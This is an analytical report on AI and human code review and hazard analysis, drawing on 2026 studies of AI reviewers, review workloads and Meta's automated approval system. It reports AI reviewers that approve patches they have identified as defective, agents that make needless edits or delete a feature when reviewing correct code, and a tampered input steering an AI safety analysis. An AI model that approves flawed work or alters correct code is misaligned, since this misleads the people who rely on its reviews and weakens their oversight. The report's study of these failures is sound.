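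Researchers have tried using language models for both methods. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which concerns medical devices, cites such work on FMEA, STPA and a related method from the process industry. Several of the cited studies date from 2023 to 2025 and used models that are now old, so they can't show how current models compare with experienced safety engineers.

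*Who Analyses the Analyser?* instead applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools themselves. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed before errors are resolved, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Teams that use a model to look for hazards should therefore include the model in the system they analyse. However, the paper offers little evidence about how many of the original system's hazards the model would find.

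For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give a model and several teams of engineers the same system, record which hazards each listed, and wait to see what went wrong in use. The results would also depend on what information each had. A model could suggest from general knowledge that targets distort behaviour, but the staff know whether the shop has a target and what they do on a busy Friday to meet it.

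### Which discoveries still need experienced people?

The claim that creative discovery resists automation treats very different failures as one problem. The evidence supports a separate answer for each kind:

| Kind of failure | Does the claim hold? | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, memory error or common security flaw | No, models find flaws faster than some teams can fix them | How many serious flaws the models still miss |
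| Broken general law | Mostly not, if the law is written down or widely known | How experienced testers would do with the same time and budget |
| Rare ordering of events | No, and people were poor at this before language models | Independent results for Project C2, including false alarms |
| Breach of an unstated expectation | Unknown | Experienced testers and current agents on the same running product |
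| Harm from how people use the system | Unknown | Current models against several expert teams, with follow-up after release |

The lack of evidence on unstated expectations and harm from use is a reason for the shop to keep people looking for these failures, preferably including someone who answers customers' complaints. It doesn't show that experienced people are better than models at finding them.

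## What do human reviewers catch that AI reviewers miss?

The best AI reviewers now find most of the bugs that people catch in code review, and many that people miss. People still raise more concerns about whether a change is complete, whether the project needs it and whether it fits earlier decisions. It is uncertain how much of this difference will last, because some of the main studies count only human comments as correct, and newer models have since replaced most of the models they tested.

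### Instructions for coding agents

The gap is widest in reviews of prose. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which tell coding agents how to work in a project. The shop's file might include the line "refund deadlines count from delivery". If someone wrote "purchase" instead of "delivery", every agent that later worked on refunds could repeat the mistake, and no compiler or test checks a sentence like that.

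In more than 70% of the pull requests, no reviewer raised a real concern about the instruction file. The researchers sorted reviewers' comments on the file into 16 kinds of concern, without seeing whether a person or an AI had written them. The table shows eight of these kinds as a share of each group's comments.

| Concern | Human comments | AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing (completeness) | 24.6% | 5.4% |
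| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The content adds nothing useful | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Security | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| A command or link does not work | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Conflict with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Formatting, spelling or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

A human reviewer at PrivateBin, for example, pointed out that the new instructions mentioned a "public" directory that the repository didn't have. At Jitsi Meet, another said that a section only listed dependencies and did nothing useful.

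AI reviewers may comment on formatting because their makers configured them to, so these shares do not measure what the models are able to find. To test that, Yang, He and Zhou had three agents review 446 of the pull requests with access to the whole repository. Two people then checked whether each review raised the same concerns as the original human reviewers, who had raised 1,912. OpenCode, running DeepSeek-v4-pro, recovered 3.9% of them, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 recovered 3.2%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 recovered 1.3%. Together, the three agents recovered 6.9%.

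Some of the misses seem to reflect too little checking more than a lack of ability. Human reviewers had flagged 38 references to files, commands or practices that never existed in the project. The agents caught none of them, although an agent can check whether a directory exists with a single command. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters and dismissed the change without discussing what the instructions said.

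### Limits of the comparison

Yang, He and Zhou call AI reviewers "structurally blind" to concerns that need judgment, and argue that the limit comes from the task rather than any one model. The study gives only weak support for this.

The answer key contains only concerns raised by humans. It excludes roughly 1,170 comments in which AI reviewers raised a concern on the original pull requests. An agent that found a real problem nobody had mentioned got no credit for it, as the researchers acknowledge. They also had no second group of people review the same files, so it's hard to say how bad 3.9% is.

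The agents also used each product's built-in review command, which probably steers them towards a few serious faults in code. A prompt that listed the 16 kinds of concern would have tested their ability better. And the models are no longer the newest.

Replaying old reviews is also difficult because facts can change after the original review. In one case, a person had confirmed that Java 21 was the current version with long-term support, but Codex and Claude Code both told the pull request's author that it was Java 25. The researchers describe Java 25 as an invented version, but it was released in September 2025 with long-term support. The agents probably named the version that was current when they were run, which was wrong for the date of the pull request.

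The study does support the narrower conclusion that a team would have missed nearly everything its own reviewers raised if it had relied only on one of these products, run in the standard way, to review its instruction files. Much of that feedback mattered to the authors, who acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed. That share is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used authors' actions as one sign that a concern was valid.

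### Bugs in code

AI reviewers do far better on code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Chenyang Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 review tasks drawn from the history of 98 open-source projects, each with one known bug. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, while the other half got through review and were reported later. The AI reviewers were not told that there was a bug to find.

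Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting only its five most important comments on each change. Each review cost $2.97 on average. Together, the human reviewers and Opus 5 would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. In five months, the share of all the bugs found by the AI reviewer rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) to 71.9% with Opus 5 (July).

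The agent caught 71.9% of the bugs and human reviewers caught 50%, but this gap doesn't show that the agent is better, because the researchers chose the bugs so that human reviewers had caught half of them. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that only an AI would have found, since a person had to find each one eventually, and it does not count false alarms. People and agents did miss different bugs. Agents did relatively better on severe bugs and reliability problems, while people did relatively better on maintainability, meaning how easy the code will be to change later.

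The choice of bugs matters even more for a claim by the developers of Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, that their tool is in some sense "already above the human level". They base this on a test drawn from 1,000 recent fixes, in which Sashiko, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53.6% of the bugs, all of which had passed human review. Human reviewers score zero on any set of bugs selected because they missed them, just as they would score 100% on a set they had caught before merging. The result is good evidence that Sashiko is worth having as a second reviewer, but it isn't evidence about whether it reviews better than people do.

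*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure, with the best systems finding about a third of 174 known defects in Python projects. It concludes that agents should assist human reviewers and should not decide what gets merged. But each defect came from a change that the project had accepted, so people had missed these defects too, and an agent that finds a third of them adds something to human review.

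Much of the difference between a third and 64.2% comes from which models the studies tested. Both studies tested GPT-5-mini, which found 33.7% of the defects in one and, in the other, 33.4% of the bugs that people had missed. The set-ups differed, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the two benchmarks are about equally hard and that newer models are better at them.

### Which bugs do AI reviewers still miss?

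A coding agent can keep the full file, the tests, the history and the documentation in view at once, whereas a person mostly reads the changed lines. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, gives this as one reason for its claim that agents supersede human inspection. But access to the code is seldom what limits agents. In CRBugBench, leading models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in only 56.2%.

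AI reviewers sometimes trusted the author's description of the code. In a task from Selenium, the browser-testing tool, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated the intended behaviour, but the code did not implement it. Every model approved the faulty condition. A comment above the shop's refund function that reads "30 days from delivery" could mislead a reviewer in the same way, although running the function with a late parcel would expose the fault. Agents spent about 75% of their turns reading and searching, and only 8% running code.

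The models were also much better at catching bugs visible in the changed lines than those that depend on other files or on knowledge of the project. This probably explains part of why their results fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from one large company's private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference statistically accounts for about a fifth of the drop. The models cannot have seen the private code in training, which may account for some of the rest.

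Project knowledge matters most when a change has no bug. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel*, looked at choices between designs that both work. For example, one patch had to clear large blocks of memory, and could either do so faster overall or let the computer respond to other tasks in the meantime. In a sample of 600 review discussions, about 60% involved at least one such choice, and about a third returned to a problem from an earlier discussion.

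The researchers then tested whether agents would raise 79 such trade-offs that human reviewers had raised. Sashiko scored highest of the existing tools, at 36%, with partial matches counted as half. The researchers' own agent, which could look up past decisions and check whether they still applied, scored 41% and raised fewer irrelevant points. All the tools ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, so a larger one might well do better. This modest improvement suggests that some apparent human judgment is memory of past arguments, and a team can give an agent a record of those.

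### Naming the defect and approving the patch

An AI reviewer can also notice a defect and let it through. In *More Effort or a Different Model?*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches had passed the project's original tests, but after checking them against the official fixes and a stricter set of tests, the researchers judged 51 wrong and 39 correct. Each reviewer received the patch and the problem it was supposed to solve, could read and run the code, and had to answer pass or fail.

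No model was reliable. At high effort, a setting that lets the model do more work before it answers, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 41% of the wrong patches. Gemini 4 Neon accepted only 10% but also rejected 33% of the correct ones, so a team's choice between them depends partly on which kind of error it would rather deal with.

The researchers give more detail for three Claude models, using slightly different labels that count 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

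| Model | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2, 2, 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 2, 3, 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 2, 7, 4 |

More effort helped every model, though Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium effort. How much an AI reviewer helps depends on how many patches are wrong to begin with. If one in six is wrong, 83% of patches are correct before review, and 91% of those that Opus approves at high effort are correct.

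Opus could reproduce many of the official fixes from memory, but this did not help it reject wrong patches. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it had fully memorized, compared with 31% for the other problems. It may have approved patches because they resembled the memorized fix, but problems with memorized fixes may also be harder to review.

In 495 reviews of wrong patches, the three models accepted the patch 290 times and rejected it 205 times. Their feedback identified the defect in 111 of the acceptances and 146 of the rejections. They therefore described the defect in 257 reviews (52%), but both described it and rejected the patch in only 29% of the 495. At the shop, an AI reviewer would be making this mistake if it wrote that the 30 days run from the order date, which may differ from the delivery date, and still approved the change.

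A review that accepts a wrong patch could be defensible if the problem description didn't clearly require the behaviour that the tests checked. After the results were in, a language model classified the 55 wrong patches on this point. It judged that the description clearly required the tested behaviour for 6 patches, did not require it for 32, and was unclear for most of the rest. At high effort, Opus accepted one of the six. If the classification is right, many of the wrong acceptances happened because nobody had said whether the behaviour mattered. Shen and colleagues note that a person should repeat the classification before anyone relies on it.

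No human reviewers judged these patches, so the experiment can't show that people would have done better. A person who knew the project might have settled the doubtful cases or asked someone who could. A team that reads only its AI reviewer's verdicts won't know that any cases were doubtful.

### What does adoption measure?

Human reviewers often ask questions to understand the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. More than 95% of AI comments were about defects or improvements to the code.

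Projects adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. Each suggestion was replacement code that the author could accept directly. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit made the line closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change was still there when the project merged the pull request.

AI reviewers made far more suggestions than people did, 88,011 compared with 25,673. At these rates, projects adopted about 14,600 suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people. Code authors also had to deal with or ignore about 73,000 AI suggestions that projects didn't adopt.

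Adoption is also an imperfect measure of value, because a good comment can lead to a different fix. The researchers examined 383 AI suggestions that someone had answered but the project had not adopted. The suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of cases. Some of the others were probably useful, since the developer fixed the problem another way in 24.0% of cases and, in a further 11.2%, said it was fixed, though the researchers found no matching change.

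Whether a suggestion is adopted also depends partly on who makes it. A contributor who ignores a maintainer may not get the change merged, while ignoring a bot usually has no consequences. CRBugBench also notes that developers accept some unhelpful human comments for social reasons. Adoption rates also count a corrected variable name the same as a fix that prevents customers from losing money. In tests by Pereira and colleagues, judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects.

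Zhong and colleagues also found that conversations had 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed human-written code. The average for human-written code was 1.76 rounds, so the difference is about one extra round in every five conversations. Some of the extra discussion had little to do with the code. In one case, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then said it couldn't. The longer conversations may mean more work for reviewers, but they do not show that people found more problems.

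The data end in November 2025, before most of the models described above were released. Anything posted from a person's account also counts as human in the data, even if an AI helped write it.

### The cost of false alarms

Kernel developers disagree about whether AI reviews are worth reading. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Andrew Morton wants to make the AI reviewer Sashiko mandatory for memory-management changes, and cites a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes and others find it too noisy. Stoakes points out that the 60% is the share of reviews, not comments, that identify a real bug. If every review had five comments, and only one comment in each successful review identified a real bug, only 12% of all comments would be right.

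Someone has to investigate the possible bugs that AI reviewers report in kernel patches, because the reviewers supply no program that demonstrates them, as *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) explains. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, the message that announced the Sashiko review tool, asks for better benchmarks, especially for false positives, and suggests collecting changes that experts agree are perfect.

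*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports a small test with five correct pull requests. When agents were told to review and fix them without help, Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 80% of runs and deleted the feature in the other 20%. Five pull requests is a very small sample, and an instruction to fix something invites an edit. But when the agents also had a separate checking tool, which reported nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. Reviewers need a way to conclude that a change is fine, and these agents didn't have one without the tool.

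### A division by type of concern

Better models and fuller project records will probably move several of these boundaries.

| Concern | Who does better now | How well established | Likely to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, broken links, conflicts between files | AI reviewers comment on these far more | Well established for instruction files | Little reason to expect it |
| Bugs visible in the changed lines | AI reviewers find many that people miss | Well established for open-source code, except for false alarms | Yes, AI reviewers are improving quickly |
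| Bugs that depend on other files or company knowledge | Unclear | AI reviewers do worse on these than on visible bugs, but a fair human figure is missing | Yes, with better models and access to records |
| Maintainability and design | People, probably | A few studies, one with only a small model | Partly, since past decisions help |
| Missing or unnecessary content | People, by a wide margin | Only for instruction files, older models and standard review commands | Probably, though nobody has measured how far |
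| Whether a known defect matters | Whoever is responsible for the product | A question of authority, which test scores do not settle | Only if the organisation delegates the decision |

A fairer comparison would give experienced reviewers and current agents the same unmerged changes, including some with nothing wrong. Other engineers would then judge every comment without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote it. This would count the valid findings and false alarms from both groups, which none of these studies does.

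## How well do experienced engineers review AI-written code?

Experience seems to help people check AI-written code, but familiarity with the particular code and its purpose may matter just as much. Even good reviewers now have far more to read. Many firms have responded by spending longer reviewing each change. At one company that set out to double its output, a growing share of changes got a quick approval or no human review. The large studies measure who reviews and how long reviews take, so they are only indirect evidence of how many faults reviewers catch.

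### Which kind of experience helps?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, who found that the developers who can evaluate, debug and check AI output are mostly experienced ones. Access to AI widened the gap between them and less experienced developers. That is plausible, because a beginner can now get working code as quickly as an expert but has seen fewer failures to compare it with.

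The company that He and colleagues studied provides figures by seniority for output, but not for checking code. The table shows how much each seniority group's monthly pull requests rose when developers started using AI.

| Level | Developers | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Individual contributor | 163 | 27% |
| Senior | 110 | 42% |
| Staff | 55 | 39% |
| Principal | 16 | 38% |
| Management | 42 | 86% |

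The differences between the four engineering levels are not statistically significant. The increase for managers is larger, probably because many had written little code before. The senior engineers a company would most want as reviewers are also submitting many more changes of their own, as is everyone else. He et al. cite other work suggesting that the extra output concentrates maintenance on a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers.

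Seniority is also only a rough measure of what a reviewer knows. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that people already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews in the November 2026 version of the study by Chen and Stratton. Woodruff concludes that firms can't fix a shortage of reviewers just by hiring, because new staff take time to learn the system. The figure shows how firms choose reviewers, not whether familiar reviewers catch more, but the choice makes sense. A colleague who spent last year handling complaints about late parcels might notice the wrong date in the refund function sooner than an engineer with 20 years' experience who joined the shop on Monday.

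### Why might a good reviewer miss an obvious fault?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. AI-written code may encourage it because the code tends to look competent. When a human colleague writes tidy code with sensible names, that is some evidence that they thought about the problem. It is much weaker evidence when the author is a model, which can write such code whether or not it has understood the problem.

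AI-written code isn't necessarily hard to read. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later maintained code written with AI's help had no more trouble than those maintaining code written without it. The shop's refund function, for example, is easy to read but wrong.

Repetition makes careful checking harder to sustain. Suppose one change in 50 contains a serious fault. A reviewer who approves everything without reading will be right 98% of the time, and may hear about the other 2% only weeks later, when a customer complains. The reviewer therefore has very little day-to-day reason to read more carefully.

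Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, made a similar argument in an interview for The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*. He called people "not terribly consistent" and said that requiring human approval isn't necessarily the gold standard. In another part of the interview, quoted by Hembree (2026) in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, he compared approving AI agents' actions to working in an emergency room full of beeping machines. New staff respond to every alarm, but after enough false ones they stop, and eventually a patient is harmed. He said people who have to approve agents' actions repeatedly do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one.

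Brandwine was talking about approving actions, which may take a few seconds each and come in a steady stream. Code review is slower and more varied, so reviewers' attention may not fall as fast. Hembree also points out that Amazon sells services for running AI agents and would benefit if customers stopped approving each action. Brandwine's argument is still a good reason to ask people for fewer approvals and save their attention for changes that need it. It is a weaker reason to replace them with models, which The Register notes are also inconsistent.

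AI reviewers can also lead to automation bias. In GitHub's *The executive's guide*, engineering teams warn that people can mistake an AI review with few comments for full validation. Every model that Shen and colleagues tested approved some wrong patches, and an engineer who relies on an approval without reading the code will let those patches through.

### More code, slower reviews

At most firms in the largest study, reviews seem to have taken longer as AI-written code spread, whereas overwhelming automation bias would have made them quicker.

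Chen and Stratton use records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. They compare how each firm changed after adopting coding agents with how firms that adopted later or not at all changed over the same period, so that changes affecting every firm cancel out. The November version of the study covers 720,542 engineers and runs to August 2026, five months longer than the August version. The figures from the November version come from Woodruff's summary.

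| Effect of adopting coding agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Finished tasks | Small increase, not statistically significant | +14%, borderline |

Both versions show much more code but only slightly more finished work. Review accounts for much of the gap. In the November version, the time from submitting a change to approval rose 56%. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, but active review also took 59% longer, and reviewers left 39% more comments per change. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell 23% while labour spent on review rose 43%. About 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

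These results led Woodruff to withdraw a claim, written earlier the same week, that most teams approve code without proper review when there is a lot of it.

Longer reviews are good evidence that reviewers are not generally approving changes without scrutiny, but they could reflect either more careful reviewing or worse code. The August version found that a larger share of changes needed revision, which suggests that worse code is at least part of the reason. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so reviewers seem to be stopping some faults.

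However, bug reports are a crude measure. They reveal little about production incidents (failures in the live system that affect users or operations), and the study has no data on these. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated changes, after which the employer required senior approval for all AI-generated code. Firms that pay to analyse their engineering may also be better organised than most.

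Faros' *Are AI coding assistants really saving time, money and effort?* reports much worse results across 22,000 developers. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, bugs per developer rose by 54%, the probability of a production incident for each merged pull request more than tripled, and 31% more code reached production without any review. But much else may have changed between those periods, and Faros sells software that tracks engineering work. Chen and Stratton's result on bugs is more reliable because they had a comparison group, but it can't show that Faros is wrong about incidents.

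### Why does extra code add so little finished software?

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that AI's effect shrinks between writing code and releasing it. They attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more of one would be useless without more of the other.

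A standard formula shows how restrictive 0.25 is. Let A be AI's contribution and H human effort, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, output is

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%, and making A infinite raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but with any weights, more code can raise output only up to a limit if human effort stays fixed.

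Human review limits software output only while releases have to wait for people. Chen and Stratton project output to 2031 under two assumptions about review. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 58% and levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341%. The first assumption looks pessimistic, given how quickly AI reviewers improved on CRBugBench in 2026. But with such a large difference in output, managers will also be tempted to speed up approvals whether or not anyone checks the code as well as before.

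### A company that ordered its engineers to double output

He and colleagues studied a company under this kind of pressure. It sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with unlimited use of AI coding tools. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

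The company reached the goal after ten months. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61. If the changes that people reviewed grew at the same rate, each reviewer had roughly three and a half times as many lines to read.

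He et al. report that the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. This doesn't necessarily mean that people reviewed less overall, because the number of pull requests grew. The next table accounts for that growth, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
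| Approved or discussed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, mostly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer still left comments in about three reviews a month, but approved twice as many changes without commenting. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The company relied on AI to review many of these, and the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

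A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, particularly if an AI reviewer had already caught the simpler mistakes. But when such approvals triple while written comments grow much more slowly, reviewers are probably reading some changes less closely.

Reviewers did not seem to scrutinize AI-authored changes less. He and colleagues compared AI-authored and other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review, but they got 9% more human comments and took 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. Any automation bias therefore did not show up as less attention to changes labeled as AI-authored. However, the label may have been applied to certain kinds of work, and by the end nearly all pull requests had it.

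### Did the thinner review let more faults through?

He and colleagues looked for repair work after changes had merged. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem. Reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for pull requests overall, so reverts became a slightly smaller share of pull requests.

The researchers also checked what developers did in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-authored change. If such changes needed unusual amounts of repair, the developers should have opened more bug fixes in the same repository. The rates at which they opened bug fixes and new features differed by 0.3 percentage points after one week and 0.6 after two. Neither difference was statistically significant.

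This is mildly reassuring, but the check would miss a fix made by a colleague or one made a month later, and He and colleagues call the result only suggestive. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6 times, faster than new features or pull requests overall. Some of these may have been repairs to old code that nobody had time for before, but the data don't show how many. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, which seems right, but all of these measures could easily miss a slow build-up of faults like the one in the refund function.

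### Do open-source projects review AI-written changes less?

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub had no review at all. Whether a pull request was reviewed depended more on the project than on whether AI or a human wrote it. Among projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests in the data, the human-written ones went unreviewed slightly more often.

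| | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI reviewers only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer | 16% | 30% | 31% |

All the projects had at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, but many may have had only one or two active developers. A developer who works alone can read an agent's change without leaving a formal review, and a project can close a pull request without reviewing it. The 61% is therefore not the share of AI-written code that reached users without anyone reading it.

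AI-written and human-written pull requests differed more in what people wrote during review than in how often people took part. In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on AI-written pull requests were commands to an AI agent, such as to fix a style error, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Excluding these commands and messages to other automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 AI-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones.

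Some of the commands may have come from careful review. A maintainer who finds the fault in the refund function might just tell the agent to fix the date, and Duma and colleagues' classifier would probably count that as steering the agent. But the remaining comments include "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so counting them all overstates how much people discussed the code. Zhong and colleagues studied the conversations themselves and found slightly more back-and-forth over AI-written code. The two studies suggest that people supervise agents differently from colleagues, and that the number of comments is a poor measure of how well they supervise them.

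### How well do reviewers think they understand the code?

In a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, paid for the survey.

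In the survey, 45% of respondents said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Reviews had become slower since their organisation adopted AI, according to 38% of respondents, while 25% said they had become faster. The sponsor has an obvious interest in the first result, but Chen and Stratton reach much the same conclusion from records of actual work.

Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system.

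Understanding what the code is meant to do is often enough, but a reviewer could summarise the refund function accurately and still miss that it counts from the wrong date.

Self-reported confidence doesn't measure how many faults these reviewers miss, and people may not be fully confident about human-written code either. Their employers often don't know how many faults get missed. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that escape into production, and 24% said it tracks no review metrics. Engineers who never learn which approvals were mistakes have little chance to improve.

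### Where will the next experienced reviewers come from?

Reviewers need to understand code that they didn't write, and relying on AI may weaken that ability. He et al. cite evidence that sustained reliance can erode the ability to evaluate and debug code, and other research in which AI assistants reduced developers' understanding and sense of ownership of their code. One tester interviewed by Santana et al. feared the same thing.

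Beginners may never acquire these skills. Code review has long been a way to pass on knowledge as well as to find faults. A junior engineer at the shop might learn why refund deadlines start at delivery because a senior colleague explains it in a review comment. If an AI reviewer approves the change first and the senior colleague then approves it without comment, the junior engineer misses that explanation.

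At the company with the doubling target, developers still had this source of training. In early 2025, the average developer submitted about 21 pull requests a month and 39% of them got a written human comment, or roughly eight a month. In April 2026, the average developer submitted 44 and 21% of them got one, or roughly nine. These are averages for all developers, and beginners may have had a different experience. A comment may also teach less when it is about code that an agent wrote and the developer barely read.

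Beginners also need jobs. In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of coding agents on engineering employment, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. Even if total employment is stable, jobs could be shifting from junior to senior staff.

Some lost skills don't matter. Few programmers today could write a large program in machine code, and software is no worse for it. An engineer who forgets the exact syntax of a database query can ask a model and test the answer. Forgetting how to investigate a wrong result would be worse, because the engineer could no longer judge whether the model's explanation was right. A model can also help beginners practise investigating, by explaining unfamiliar code or setting debugging exercises, so its effect on their skill probably depends on whether they use it before or after trying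 to work out the answer themselves.

Employers can test whether engineers' reviewing skill is fading by applying the idea behind mutation testing to reviewers. They could plant a few realistic faults in changes that will never be merged, mix these with correct changes, and ask junior and senior engineers to review them all, sometimes with an AI review and sometimes without. This would show how many faults each group catches, how many false alarms each raises, and whether an AI review that reports no problems makes engineers miss more faults. A senior engineer could then go over the missed faults with the junior engineers.

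## Which changes need a human reviewer?

People should review changes that could do serious or lasting harm, and changes that settle a question only someone at the organisation has the authority to settle. Many routine changes can probably go through on automated checks alone. Hundreds of thousands already do at Meta, although Meta's results don't show that automated review is better than human review. Who wrote a change is a less reliable guide to whether it needs a human reviewer. In March 2026, news outlets reported that Amazon had introduced a rule based on authorship in response to outages, but the rule would probably not have prevented the worst of them.

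Experienced reviewers can't give every change their full attention, so organisations must ration it. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) questions leaving all the reviewing to models, asking "what independent evidence remains" when one model writes a change and another approves it. Bhati proposes matching the checks to the risk. A documentation fix may need very little checking, while a high-risk change may need static analysis (automated inspection of code without running it), tests from both people and machines, approval from the code's owner, and a trial release to a small share of users.

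### How Meta sorts its changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system along these lines that Meta has built. Over one year, significant lines per change landed (merged into the shared code) by a person rose by 105.9%, and changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures apply to the same work, each developer was producing about 3.1 times as many lines for someone to review. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

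The system, called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), has five stages. A change that fails any of them goes to a person.

1. RADAR identifies the source of the change, which may be a person or one of several automated tools.
2. Eligibility rules exclude some kinds of code, authors and tools altogether.
3. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta expresses its thresholds as percentiles, so P20 admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest risk.
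4. An AI reviewer reads the code and looks for signs of safety and risk. Removing unused code, adding tests and restructuring code without altering its behaviour all count as safe. Bugs, security flaws and large structural changes count as risks. The AI reviewer can approve a change only if it finds no risks and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
5. Deterministic checks, which give the same answer every time, come last. Adams and colleagues say little about these. The clearest example they give, an acceptable result from automated builds and tests, is part of the eligibility stage for human-written changes.

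The requirements for human review depend on the source. A codemod is a tool that makes the same kind of edit across many files. A runbook is a stored prompt with instructions for Meta's coding agent, RACER, to do one routine job, such as removing unused code.

| Source | Requirements before review | Risk threshold | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | Someone has approved the codemod | None | No |
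| Codemod that uses a language model | Someone has reviewed its configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| RACER runbook | No incidents in 60 days, few reverts or rejections, enough landed changes, a daily limit | Safest 50% if on an approved list, otherwise safest 20% | Yes |
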